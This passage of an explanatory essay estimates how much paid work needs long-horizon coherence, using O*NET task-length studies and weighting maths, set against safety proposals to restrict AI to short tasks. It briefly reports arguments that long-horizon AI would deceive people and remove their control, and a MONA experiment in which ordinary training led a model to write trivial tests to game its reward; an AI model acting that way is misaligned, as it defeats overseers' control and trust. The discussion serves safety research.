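# How much economically valuable work requires long-horizon coherence

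## The question and what makes a task long

Long-horizon coherence is the ability to keep aims, plans and earlier results consistent across many steps that depend on one another. Some paid work needs a lot of it. An engineer who spends eight months on a bridge has to make the last drawings agree with choices from the first weeks. Other work needs very little, since a call-centre worker can forget one caller before the next one rings. How the economy's work divides between these extremes is an empirical question. In practical terms, the question is how much valuable work would remain out of reach if AI systems could do only tasks that take a competent person an hour, or at most a day.

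AI safety researchers ask this question because long-term planning is one of their worries. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that a system which maximises reward over a long time horizon has a strong incentive to deceive people and remove their control over it, since they might otherwise withhold the reward. They doubted that testing would reveal this tendency, and proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners. A short-task system receives, or can complete, only tasks up to some set length, and carries no aims from one task to the next. It would have less to gain from deceiving people or removing their control, because the reward would arrive after its task had ended, but it would also be less useful. Jan Leike and colleagues noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that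 agents trained only on present reward might be safer but would perform worse. Google DeepMind warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a naive version of such training might produce agents incapable of long-term planning, and so unfit for many of the uses people want. How much usefulness would be lost depends on how much of the economy's work consists of long tasks.

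### What an estimate needs

Most attempts to answer the question start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists the tasks in each occupation, roughly 19,000 in all, and the department updates it using surveys, expert interviews and job postings. O\*NET and the government's labour statistics share a classification of occupations, so researchers can link the tasks to official figures on employment and pay.

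A task here is a kind of activity, such as "prepare financial reports". A task instance is one occurrence of it, such as preparing this quarter's report. Task length is the working time a competent human needs for one task instance, excluding time spent waiting. O\*NET does not record task lengths, so researchers have to supply them.

Lengths alone do not settle the question. An estimate also needs a weight for the value of each piece of work and a rule for what a given AI system can reach. Put together, they give a share:

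$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, r(t_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *i* indexes task instances, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the length of instance *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight, and *r(t)* is the probability that the system completes an instance of length *t* acceptably. For a system that is flawless except for a strict one-hour limit, *r* is 1 up to an hour and 0 beyond it. When the weights are hours or pay, *R* is the reachable share, meaning the share of total hours or of the wage bill (total pay) that the system could take over.

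The choice of weight can matter more than anything else in the formula. If a bookkeeper spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week answering 48 ten-minute queries and the other 32 hours on one report, a system with a one-hour limit covers 48 of the 49 task instances, or 98%, but only 8 of the 40 hours, or 20%. The formula also rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that success depends only on task length, though a system may fail a two-minute task because it requires manual work. The second is that an employer could separate each task instance from the rest of the job.

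### Horizon length before AI agents

The idea of sorting work by horizon is older than AI agents that can do much of it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, roughly a system that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Her estimate multiplied the computation a model performs per second of experience by the amount of experience it needs:

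$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is computation per "subjective second" (a second of experience at human pace), *P* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and *KP<sup>α</sup>* is the number of learning episodes that a model of that size requires. *H*, the effective horizon length, is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to it has made its performance better or worse, according to Cotra's report as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. Because *H* is a multiplier, training with longer horizons takes more computation. Cotra's short band ran from one second to about 17 minutes, her medium band from there to about 1.7 weeks, and her long band from there to about 32 years, with a median of a year. Her median estimate of the computation required rose from about 10<sup>31</sup>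 operations in the short band to about 10<sup>38</sup> in the long one.

Cotra also made an early guess at the economic question. She thought it likely that networks trained on short-horizon problems could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour, whether labour is weighted by hours, wages or value added. She based this on examples such as customer service, personal assistance, routine coding and repetitive factory work, rather than on a count of tasks. She also pointed out that some long jobs contain short stretches. Much of a venture capitalist's work consists of roughly independent "episodes" of learning about a company and deciding whether to invest, even if the professional relationships around them last for years.

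Her horizon is a property of a training problem, however, and it can be much shorter than the activity the model learns. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but the right reply to most remarks depends on what the customer has just said, so she expected the effective horizon to be shorter than the call. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota played strongly with a training horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

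Present usage owes more to Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposed grading artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with people given limited time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts who get time *t*. On Ngo's scale, a one-second AGI can recognise objects in images, and a one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI can develop a new app or negotiate a business deal, and a one-month AGI can found a startup or supervise a large project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later used human working time to measure what systems can do. Its measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which METR predicts that a system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

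Ngo's scale more or less stops at a year. He granted that some projects take longer, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, but said that people can almost always break them into subtasks that don't require the full context. If he is right, the demand for coherence levels off, and an economy full of ten-year projects would not need AI that can stay coherent for ten years. But finding the right way to break up a proof is often the hard part of the mathematics, and whoever does it needs the full context.

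A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten can answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions he has built up over decades, and asked whether those are one-second tasks. The reader himself had spent a month or two puzzling over a new kind of lidar (a laser rangefinder), after which he could list the consequences of any design change at once. Ngo replied that a month of new research on lidar is a one-month task, and that it is unfair to compare an AI system with an expert on questions the expert has just spent a month studying. This seems an adequate defence of a scale for ranking AI systems. It is less helpful for reading task lengths off a list of occupational tasks, where the quick answer appears as a short task and the months of learning behind it may not appear at all.

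### Length and coherence

Working time is a stand-in for how much a task demands of an ability that one hackathon project, which estimated the lengths of O\*NET tasks, called "sequential coherence". The project defined this as keeping up the quality of one's performance across an extended sequence of steps. Other things being equal, a task that takes more sequential steps demands more of it. This definition is a sensible start, but it doesn't specify what counts as a step, and careless counting quickly leads to errors.

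A task's length should be measured by the steps it requires, not the steps a particular worker happens to take. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) defined a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions with which an ideal agent could finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website, for example, takes eight. They contrasted this with an agent that performs 50 actions on a short task because it keeps failing at one simple sub-task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between required and realised horizons, and notes that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. In one run from that study, the agent took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

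Even the minimum number of actions a task needs doesn't show whether those actions depend on one another. To capture this, *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) borrows two quantities from parallel computing, work and depth. Work is the number of operations a task needs when the state of the environment is known. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the worker has to read the output of one turn before choosing the commands for the next. Renaming ten thousand files by a fixed rule takes a lot of work but has a depth of about one, while tracing a fault through six programs, each of which points to the next, takes little work but has a depth of six. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) uses a similar measure, "dependency depth", which is the number of stages on the deepest chain a task requires, and cautions that two tasks that take humans equally long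 may differ substantially in it.

Depth tracks the need for coherence more closely than step count does, but it doesn't capture how far back the dependence reaches. Someone adding up a column of a thousand figures needs only the running total at each step, whereas a novelist's fortieth chapter has to agree with the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers a looser criterion that is therefore worth keeping alongside the numbers. Under it, a task is long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions. Step counts also don't carry over well from one kind of work to another. Wang and colleagues observed that a robot-controlling agent may move a single block reliably but fail completely when the job takes three moves in sequence, while web agents can remain robust at similar step counts.

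### Hard cases

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A manager could give the problems to a thousand people and collect the answers an hour later. Searching for scattered facts in a text of ten million words can be divided up in the same way. METR's contrasting example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Eight hours of such debugging may demand more coherence than the thousand hours of mathematics, and extra staff would not shorten it much.

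The distinction between the two is a little less clear than the example suggests. When Wang and colleagues built long tasks by joining independent short ones, they added a term for coordination, because a robot that stacks cubes and then moves a cylinder has to check that it did not knock the cylinder over in between. Separate tasks in a shared workplace also require some of this coordination, though a thousand mathematics problems on paper require almost none.

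A semester-long economics course is harder to place. An occupational list might contain it as the single task "teach economic theories", but the course consists of a syllabus, several dozen lectures, students' questions and a lot of marking, and hardly any of these takes more than a day. The task is short if an instance is one lecture, but runs to some hundreds of hours if it is the whole course. The definition of a task instance allows both readings, and the choice between them will often depend on how a list happens to be worded. The work requires the same coherence either way, because the ninth lecture has to build on what the students took from the eighth, and the examination has to match what the lecturer actually taught. A list that divides the course into lectures therefore makes the work look less demanding than it is.

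Some tasks consist mostly of waiting. A lawyer who settles an estate might put in thirty hours over a year, with weeks between letters while banks and courts reply. Task length counts only the thirty hours, which is correct as a measure of labour, since a slow bank adds no steps. But whoever does the work has to keep track of the aim and the state of the file across every gap. People do this with memory and paper, and an AI system could do it with stored notes. A short-task system that carries no aims forward would need somebody to restart the case after each reply and explain its purpose. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) makes the related point that a long-horizon task can still fit within a short context (the text a model can take in at once) if the software around the model summarises or discards intermediate results, at some risk to correctness.

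A pilot's work on a ten-hour flight, by contrast, usually needs less coherence than its length suggests. During the cruise, the crew watch instruments, talk to controllers and compare the aircraft's position with the plan. Each check depends on the present readings and the flight plan, and rather little on the check two hours earlier. Airlines rely on this when they have a relief crew take over partway through a long flight after a briefing. If an engine fails, however, the crew may face a dozen decisions in a few minutes, each of which limits the next, so the time taken understates the coherence required.

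Human time tends to overstate the need for coherence when the hours come from repetition, watching, or slow single steps. It tends to understate the need when decisions are dense, when a list splits a connected project into pieces, or when the worker brings knowledge that took years to acquire. Expertise is especially hard to account for. In the podcast episode AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the same few minutes for people who can do them, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein, a METR researcher, answered that METR wants to exclude expertise and measure something like the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted this was hard to define. He also described a METR task, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm,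 that takes a long time more because of the expertise involved than because it requires a long series of actions.

The main reason to use time is that people can measure, or at least guess, how long a piece of work takes, whereas no established measure sorts occupational tasks by their dependent steps. It is also reasonable to expect longer tasks to have more steps on average. Human time is therefore adequate for ranking large groups of tasks but a poor guide to any single one. There is no particular reason to expect its errors to cancel out across the whole economy, since long tasks may be mostly repetition in one industry, and long projects may be split into short tasks in another.

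### Limits by design and limits of ability

An AI system may not complete long tasks because someone has restricted it, or because it tries them and fails. The safety proposals are about restricting systems, but most of the available evidence is about systems that try and fail.

Restrictions take several forms, and few are defined by human working time. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. He argues, in a way that resembles induction, that if sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions have proved very low-risk in practice, then sequences of *T* actions are low-risk and a regulator can permit them. He counts actions because they are easy to log, whereas nobody can fully observe the state of the world in which an agent acts. Koen Holtman, in *Counterfactual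 Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), described an agent that plans only *N* time steps ahead but goes on acting indefinitely, so it could work for a year without ever planning that far ahead.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the limit into training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, favours actions that lead to high total reward over everything that follows. MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's approval:

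$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{\pi} \left( r^{I}(s, \pi(s)) + r^{A}(s, \pi(s)) \right)$$

The agent's policy *π* picks an action in state *s*, *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward, and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. The MONA version earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. A MONA agent can take part in long projects as long as the overseer can recognise good steps. However, it loses strategies whose merit the overseer cannot see, and a table of task lengths would not show that loss.

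Estimates built on AI failures therefore do not carry over directly to restricted systems, partly because the restriction may use a different unit. METR stresses that its time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent limited to one hour of running time might thus finish work that takes a person most of a day. A limit of one hour of human-equivalent work would be much tighter. A cap on actions would set yet another limit, because agents often write in one go what a programmer writes in many rounds.

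The rule *r(t)* also has a different shape in the two cases. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour fails about half of METR's hour-long tasks and some shorter ones, and occasionally completes a three-hour task. A much stronger system under a one-hour limit may do nearly everything below the limit and nothing above it. Figures from the weaker system therefore understate what the restricted system can do below the limit and, unless someone divides the longer work into permitted pieces, overstate what it can do above it.

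That exception could be large. Cotra suggested training models on the short steps of reasoning people use when they deliberate, then combining those steps into long decisions. Joe Carlsmith argued in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that people could sometimes use a short-horizon AI to reach a long-term goal they could not reach alone, by rewarding each step they recognise as serving it. He said this seems quite a bit safer than giving the AI the long-term goal. He acknowledged that some work may be too hard for people to check even step by step, and that developers who train long-horizon systems directly might outcompete those who do not.

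The limit set by models' ability rises with each generation, while the limit set by a regulator stays fixed. If forecasts that AI agents will soon manage week-long tasks are right, a one-day limit would then lose more economic value than it does now, because it would forbid work that the agents could otherwise do.

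## How long the tasks in occupations take

O\*NET doesn't list how long tasks take, so researchers have estimated this in three ways. A hackathon team asked a language model, a group at MIT asked workers, and Anthropic had its Claude models infer task lengths from their conversations with users. All three found that tasks usually take hours rather than weeks, but they differ a good deal on how many take much longer.

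### A language model's estimates

The hackathon team worked at a 2025 event on the economics of AI, held with the AI safety organisation Apart Research. It timed only tasks that people can do remotely, because it expected near-term automation to come mostly from software agents. The research organisation Epoch AI had already used the language model GPT-4o to sort every O\*NET task by whether a person could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. About 34% of tasks could be done this way, leaving a little over 6,000 to time.

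Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then estimated lower and upper bounds on how long a person would need for each task, excluding waiting, from the task's description and some details about the occupation. The team worked out times for about a hundred tasks by hand, using data where possible, and kept changing the model and the prompt until the model's estimates agreed well enough with the team's. This is a sensible way to tune a model but a weak test of its accuracy, because the hand estimates rested partly on judgement and the team reported no check on tasks that weren't used in the tuning.

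By these estimates, people can finish about 80% of the tasks within eight hours of work. Few tasks take more than a week, and only a handful take more than six months. The team concluded that coherence was less of an obstacle to automation than they had expected.

That conclusion depends heavily on which bound one uses. Three quarters of the tasks take a day or less by the lower bounds, and six days or less by the upper bounds. The 80% headline therefore seems closer to the lower bounds than to the middle of the range. The team combined its task lengths with METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a sixfold difference amounts to about a year and a half of progress. But if the upper bounds are right, a fixed one-day limit would exclude many more tasks than the headline suggests.

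For 90% of tasks, the upper bound is at most ten times the lower one, so the range for a single task could still be two to twenty hours. The range is much wider for vaguely described tasks, such as doing research in a field and publishing the findings, which is listed as taking from 40 hours to a year. The team called this a 216-fold difference, which assumes a year of 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours each. With a working year of about 2,000 hours, the difference would be fiftyfold. Elsewhere the team counted a day as eight hours of work, so "six days" could mean either 48 hours or 144.

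The team also estimated the dollar value of the shorter tasks. It found that about 80% of tasks fit within a working day in each of the five occupation groups with the most remote work, except architecture and engineering. It then assumed that AI could automate 80% of the tasks in all five groups, and valued this at $3.72 trillion. That implies a total of about $4.65 trillion for the five groups, presumably their annual pay. The calculation treats 80% of tasks as 80% of value, which would be badly wrong for the bookkeeper with one long report. The team called the figure a simplification, and it is best read as the five groups' pay multiplied by 0.8.

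### Times reported by workers

People who do a job should know more about how long its tasks take than a language model reading one line about them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected workers' reports of how long tasks take, in a survey meant mainly to find out how often workers would accept AI-written answers. They began with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a text-only language model could save a worker more than 10% of the time the task takes. About 63% qualified, nearly twice the share that Epoch AI counted as remote, mainly because a task could qualify even if only part of it involved text.

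The researchers had GPT-5 write specific instances of each task, in about 150 words, so that workers would know exactly what they were timing. They used Prolific, a website for paid surveys, to recruit Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each participant confirmed that an instance was realistic and representative, rated five answers to it without knowing that AI models had written them, and reported how long the work takes. The results cover 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

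Most instances take between one and ten hours. The median is 2.75 hours, a tenth take half an hour or less, and a tenth take 25 hours or more. The mean is 10.6 hours, almost four times the median, because a small number of long instances raise it. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the median and the 90th percentile suggests that roughly 70% of instances take eight hours or less, not far below the hackathon's 80%. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but both groups worked from the same O\*NET descriptions, so any distortion from those descriptions would affect both estimates.

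The 1st and 99th percentiles are about 6 minutes and 5 days. The paper's charts mark eight hours and one day as different lengths, so a day appears to mean 24 hours. Five days would then be 120 hours, or three 40-hour working weeks. If workers gave their longer answers in days and meant eight-hour working days, this conversion would have tripled those answers.

A few of the instances give a better sense of what these durations refer to:

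- **Five minutes:** a waiter writes three bills by hand for a party of five after the till breaks down, with happy-hour discounts, two tax rates and a gift card to take into account.
- **Half an hour:** a teacher helps a student with dyslexia revise a literary essay due the next day.
- **Four hours:** a project manager prepares 10 to 12 slides on a software project that is in its fifth month of nine.
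- **One week:** a training specialist designs a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

The last two are both part of much longer projects. Preparing the slides takes four hours, but somebody has to keep the project on course for nine months. Designing the leadership programme takes a week, but running it means choosing the participants, finding them mentors, rotating them through new roles and measuring their progress a year later. A worker's reported time for either instance could be quite accurate and still give little indication of how long the surrounding work needs to stay coherent.

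The survey's design made such a slice likely. The researchers told GPT-5 to describe a single coherent situation that a good answer could address in three pages or less. They also required every instance to include all the necessary information and to call for only text in response. They acknowledge that this excludes work that depends on opening and editing files, using software or going back and forth with other people. A month spent tracing a fault through a company's accounts would be very difficult to fit into this format.

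The instructions may also have lengthened some routine tasks, because they called for scenarios that would test advanced knowledge and practical expertise. The waiter's bills, for example, are much more awkward than most. An ordinary bill takes less than five minutes, and ordinary bills are far more common. The survey includes at most two instances of each task and counts each instance equally, so its median describes a list of tasks and doesn't reflect how often each kind of instance comes up in a working week.

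Workers' memories are another source of error. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, point out that researchers understand people's recall of time mainly for periods of seconds or minutes. Longer periods are harder to study because other activities interrupt the work and make its true duration difficult to measure. The reports are therefore weakest for the long tasks that matter most here. Nearly all the workers also gave their times after reading the five answers, which may have affected how much work they thought was involved. The researchers also excluded people who gave implausible completion times, as one of several quality checks that together removed about 43% of the data first collected. This was prudent, but a truthful report of a three-month task might also have looked implausible.

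### Times inferred from conversations

Using real AI conversations avoids the need to invent examples of tasks. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) took 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service and had Claude estimate how long a skilled professional would need to do the same work without AI. The average was about 1.4 hours. Claude could see the particular contract or spreadsheet the user was working on, whereas Gemini had only a general description. This helps because tasks of the same kind can vary widely in length. Tamkin and McCrory note that some reports take five minutes and others take five days.

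One check on Claude's estimates was to reword the question, for instance by asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" rather than a "skilled professional", and compare the answers over 1,800 conversations for each wording. The correlations were between 0.89 and 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the estimates are stable across wordings, but not that they are accurate.

The more informative check used software tickets, which are short requests for a fix or a new feature. They came from open-source projects whose developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and then recorded how long it took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the title and description. On a sample of 1,000 tickets, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' estimates. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the tickets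 in the right order.) Tamkin and McCrory conclude that Claude is only slightly worse than the developers, which is fair for ordering tickets. The gap was wider on the logarithm of time, where the correlations were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in actual times that the estimates accounted for, which was about 21% for Claude and 45% for the developers. Giving Claude ten tickets with their true times raised its logarithmic correlation only to 0.48 and lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

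Claude also overestimated how long short tickets would take and underestimated long ones, so its estimates varied less than the actual times. Anyone estimating with little information tends to do this. If a ticket's title gives no hint that the bug will take three weeks to find, a guess near the usual time is reasonable. But a set of such guesses will include hardly any three-week bugs, even when the real workload contains several.

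The effect on the tail can be large. Suppose a typical task takes two hours and the estimates, on a logarithmic scale, are only half as far from two hours as the true times are. A task that takes 200 hours, a hundred times the typical length, would then be estimated at 20 hours, so a count of tasks longer than a working week would miss it. A task that takes just over a minute would be estimated at 12 minutes. The average may be about right even though the shortest tasks are overestimated and the longest underestimated. Tamkin and McCrory therefore warn that true task lengths probably vary more than their estimates do. They also found that Claude tends to overestimate, so most tasks may be a little shorter than reported even though the longest are longer.

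The hackathon estimates probably have the same problem. Gemini's errors may not match Claude's, but it was given even less information than a software ticket provides. Compression mainly moves extreme values toward the middle, so the finding that few tasks take more than a week is the least secure part of the result. The finding that most tasks take less than a day is safer.

Another difficulty is that people are likely to bring a chatbot work they expect it to do well. In 2025 that often meant a piece of something larger, such as one clause of a contract or one function in a program. Users may also spread the same work over several conversations, each counted separately. The average of 1.4 hours is a reasonable estimate of the size of the pieces people gave to Claude, but it is little help in estimating the size of the jobs those pieces came from.

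### Why the averages differ

The MIT survey and the Claude conversations both provide averages by job family, and the gaps between them are wide.

| Job family | Workers' reports, Mertens and colleagues (hours) | Claude's estimates, Tamkin and McCrory (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| Arts and media | 14.1 | 1.6 |
| Legal | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| Education | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 5.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
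| Food preparation | 2.4 | about 0.5 |
| Transportation | 1.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Healthcare support | 1.3 | about 0.5 |

In the survey, architecture and engineering tasks take the longest on average, at 21.3 hours, followed by computing tasks at 20.2 hours. Healthcare support tasks take the least time. In both sources, professional and managerial tasks generally take longer than support tasks, but the survey's management tasks are about eight times as long as those in the conversations.

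Part of the gap comes from how the two sources average task times. Tamkin and McCrory took the median time for each O\*NET task before comparing occupations, so one very long conversation had little influence. The survey reports means, and a few answers of several weeks can raise a family's mean considerably. The usual computing task may therefore take less than the 20-hour average. Claude's compressed estimates may explain some of the remaining gap.

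Most of the remaining difference is probably because the two groups timed different things. A manager may spend two weeks on a budget and ask a chatbot to check one table in it. The survey is more likely to record the budget, though in a version short enough to describe in 150 words, while the chat data record the table. The survey is therefore the better guide to how much coherence the economy's work requires. The conversations are more useful for showing which pieces of work people already find convenient to separate from the rest.

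Some work hardly appears in the conversations. Tamkin and McCrory found that software developers used Claude to write and test programs, but not to any meaningful extent to supervise other programmers or coordinate the installation of systems. Teachers used it to plan lessons, but not to run school clubs or enforce classroom rules. Supervising a team consists of many short conversations, but what a supervisor says in one often depends on what somebody promised a month earlier. Leaving such tasks out makes work as a whole look shorter and less connected than it is.

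### Projects that a task list breaks up

O\*NET's task descriptions are often very broad, which affects the results in ways that more accurate timing could not correct. Epoch AI, in a proposal for a more detailed task list covering AI research, complained that the most detailed O\*NET description of an AI engineer's work could apply to almost anything the engineer does with software. Such a description covers both a ten-minute repair and a six-month effort to build a new system, so the task's estimated length depends on which reading the estimator picks, as with the economics course.

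Elsewhere, the list splits up work that belongs together. Someone launching a new product will study the market, set a budget, supervise staff, negotiate with suppliers and report to the board. An occupational list can include each of these as a separate task that takes a few hours or days, but it has no obvious place for the launch itself, which may take two years and involve people in a dozen occupations. O\*NET was designed to describe what workers in an occupation do, not to list projects.

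None of the three estimates can show how long a whole project like the launch takes, because all three are built on separate tasks. Gemini estimated how long each listed task takes, GPT-5 wrote examples of the tasks, and Anthropic's researchers sorted conversations by task. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that formal task descriptions rarely include relationships, tacit knowledge and judgement under uncertainty, and that the connections between tasks may matter as much to productivity as the time saved on each. Even if few tasks take longer than a week, most professionals could still spend most of their time on projects that last for months.

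A long project such as a product launch may not need one worker, or one AI system, to keep track of all of it from start to finish. Companies split up launches so that different people can do the parts. The data don't measure how much those people need to know about one another's work, so the share of tasks that take under eight hours is not a reliable estimate of the share of work that a system with an eight-hour limit could do alone.

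### Short tasks that need hands

Physical work is missing from most of these figures. The hackathon team removed it at the start. Mertens and colleagues kept tasks with some physical content but asked only about the part that a written answer could cover, so their figure of 1.3 hours for healthcare support barely measures the time spent lifting or washing patients. Their average of 12.1 hours for construction and extraction comes from only 665 ratings and presumably reflects planning and estimating rather than digging. Restaurants, construction, retail and healthcare delivery accounted for few of the Claude conversations.

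How much work this leaves out depends on what one counts. Epoch AI found that 34% of tasks were remote, but only about 13% of occupations had five top tasks that were all remote. An earlier study by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. It classified jobs using survey answers about working conditions, such as how often people used email or worked outdoors. Epoch AI suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the different purposes of the two classifications. During the pandemic, people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person, so a study of what could continue in an emergency will count more jobs as remote than a study of what software agents might soon take over.

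Yes-or-no labels also work poorly for compound tasks. "Diagnose and repair heating systems" gets one label, though much of the diagnosis is reasoning and the repair requires tools. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, split such tasks using a more detailed list of activities that O\*NET links to them, which turned 18,796 tasks into 23,850 task-activity pairs. Language models from three companies then classified each pair. Weighted by hours worked, 48.9% of US labour was purely digital, 14.8% required sensing the surroundings or moving through them, and 36.3% required handling objects.

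An AI system may be unable to do a physical task even if the task is short. Turning a patient in bed takes a few minutes and needs almost no coherence over time, but a system that only produces text cannot do it, whatever its time horizon. Adding physical tasks to the distribution might well raise the share of short tasks without raising the share that such a system could take over.

The boundary between cognitive and physical work is not entirely firm. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* describes how one of its authors used photographs and Claude to diagnose and repair household plumbing without calling a plumber, though a person still had to do the physical work. Robots can already do some structured physical work, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga mention a warehouse robot that succeeds in 98% of its tasks. But a better sense of touch or a cheaper robot extends the range of work AI can do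 without changing how long a system can stay coherent.

This probably reduces the economic loss from a limit on task length, at least for now. By Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's count, about half of US working hours involve something that a purely digital system could not do by itself even without such a limit. The limit therefore matters only for the digital half, where fields such as computing and management have the longest average durations in the MIT survey. If capable robots become common, the length of physical tasks will start to matter too, and none of these three sets of times covers those tasks properly.

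## Counting tasks, hours or wages

The hackathon found that people can finish about 80% of remote tasks within eight hours, which is a share of tasks. The share of working hours spent on short tasks also depends on how long the long tasks are and how often each task comes up. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the same 80% could mean that short tasks take up four fifths of working hours or only one fifth.

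### Weighting tasks by length

Suppose that task lengths are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is a common shape for quantities, such as incomes, that have many moderate values and a few very large ones. Two numbers describe it: the median length *m*, and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of length, which measures how widely lengths vary. The share of task instances no longer than a limit *H* is then Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

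$$z = \frac{\ln H - \ln m}{\sigma}$$

The number *z* is the normal score of that share. For a share of 80%, it is about 0.84.

Now give each instance a weight of *t<sup>k</sup>*, where *t* is its length. If *k* is 0, every instance counts once, and if *k* is 1, each counts in proportion to its hours. Writing *x* for ln *t* and μ for ln *m*, the weighted distribution of *x* is

$$e^{kx}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-\mu-k\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

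This is a bell curve of the same width, moved up by *k*σ². The weighted share of work within the limit is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln H - \mu - k\sigma^2}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi(z - k\sigma)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of task instances take eight hours or less and the median is four hours. Then σ is ln(8/4) divided by 0.84, or about 0.82, and the instances of eight hours or less account for Φ(0.84 − 0.82), or about 51%, of hours. If the median is two hours instead, σ is about 1.65 and the share falls to about 21%.

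If 80% of instances fit within eight hours, a lower median leaves a smaller share of total hours in tasks within that limit, because task lengths must be more spread out. With a median of four hours, the longest 1% of instances take more than 27 hours each and account for about 7% of all hours. With a median of two hours, the longest 1% take more than 92 hours each and account for a quarter. Statisticians call this effect size bias, the subject of *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010). Size bias also explains why a passenger who arrives at a random time tends to land in one of the longer gaps between buses.

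In real data, a few long tasks can account for most of the hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates shares of hours for two sets of software tasks, as part of a model of how AI might speed up AI research. The first set contains 96 tasks from METR's test suite that METR had timed people doing. Their median length is 0.4 hours and three quarters take less than 1.3 hours, yet the 15 tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total time. Tasks longer than eight hours account for 37%. The second set contains 246 fixes and features that experienced developers worked on in their own open-source projects. Their median length is 1.2 hours. Tasks longer than four hours account for 32% of the total time, and tasks longer than eight hours account for 10%.

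The lognormal formula fits the developers' work closely. Using that work's median and its 90th percentile of 3.8 hours, it predicts that tasks longer than four hours take up 33% of the hours and tasks longer than eight take up 11%. It does worse on METR's tasks, where it predicts 82% and 72%. The longest METR task with a measured time takes 18.5 hours, but a lognormal distribution with that much spread would include some far longer ones. Neither set is a sample of ordinary work, since METR built its tasks to test AI agents and the developers were told to choose work of at most two hours.

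Tadepalli described the long tasks with a different curve, a Pareto distribution, under which each doubling of the limit covers the same fraction of the hours still beyond it. For METR's tasks, that fraction is about 30% when the fit uses all tasks longer than one hour, but about 60% when it uses only those longer than four hours. A true Pareto tail would give similar fractions from either starting point. A lognormal distribution would produce a rising fraction, but so could the lack of measured tasks beyond 18.5 hours. The choice of curve matters when deciding whether to raise a one-day limit to two days or to a month, because a Pareto tail leaves more work in the very longest tasks.

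In the MIT survey, roughly 70% of instances take eight hours or less. Those instances account for only about 14% of hours under the formula, assuming every instance is equally common.

### How often short tasks recur

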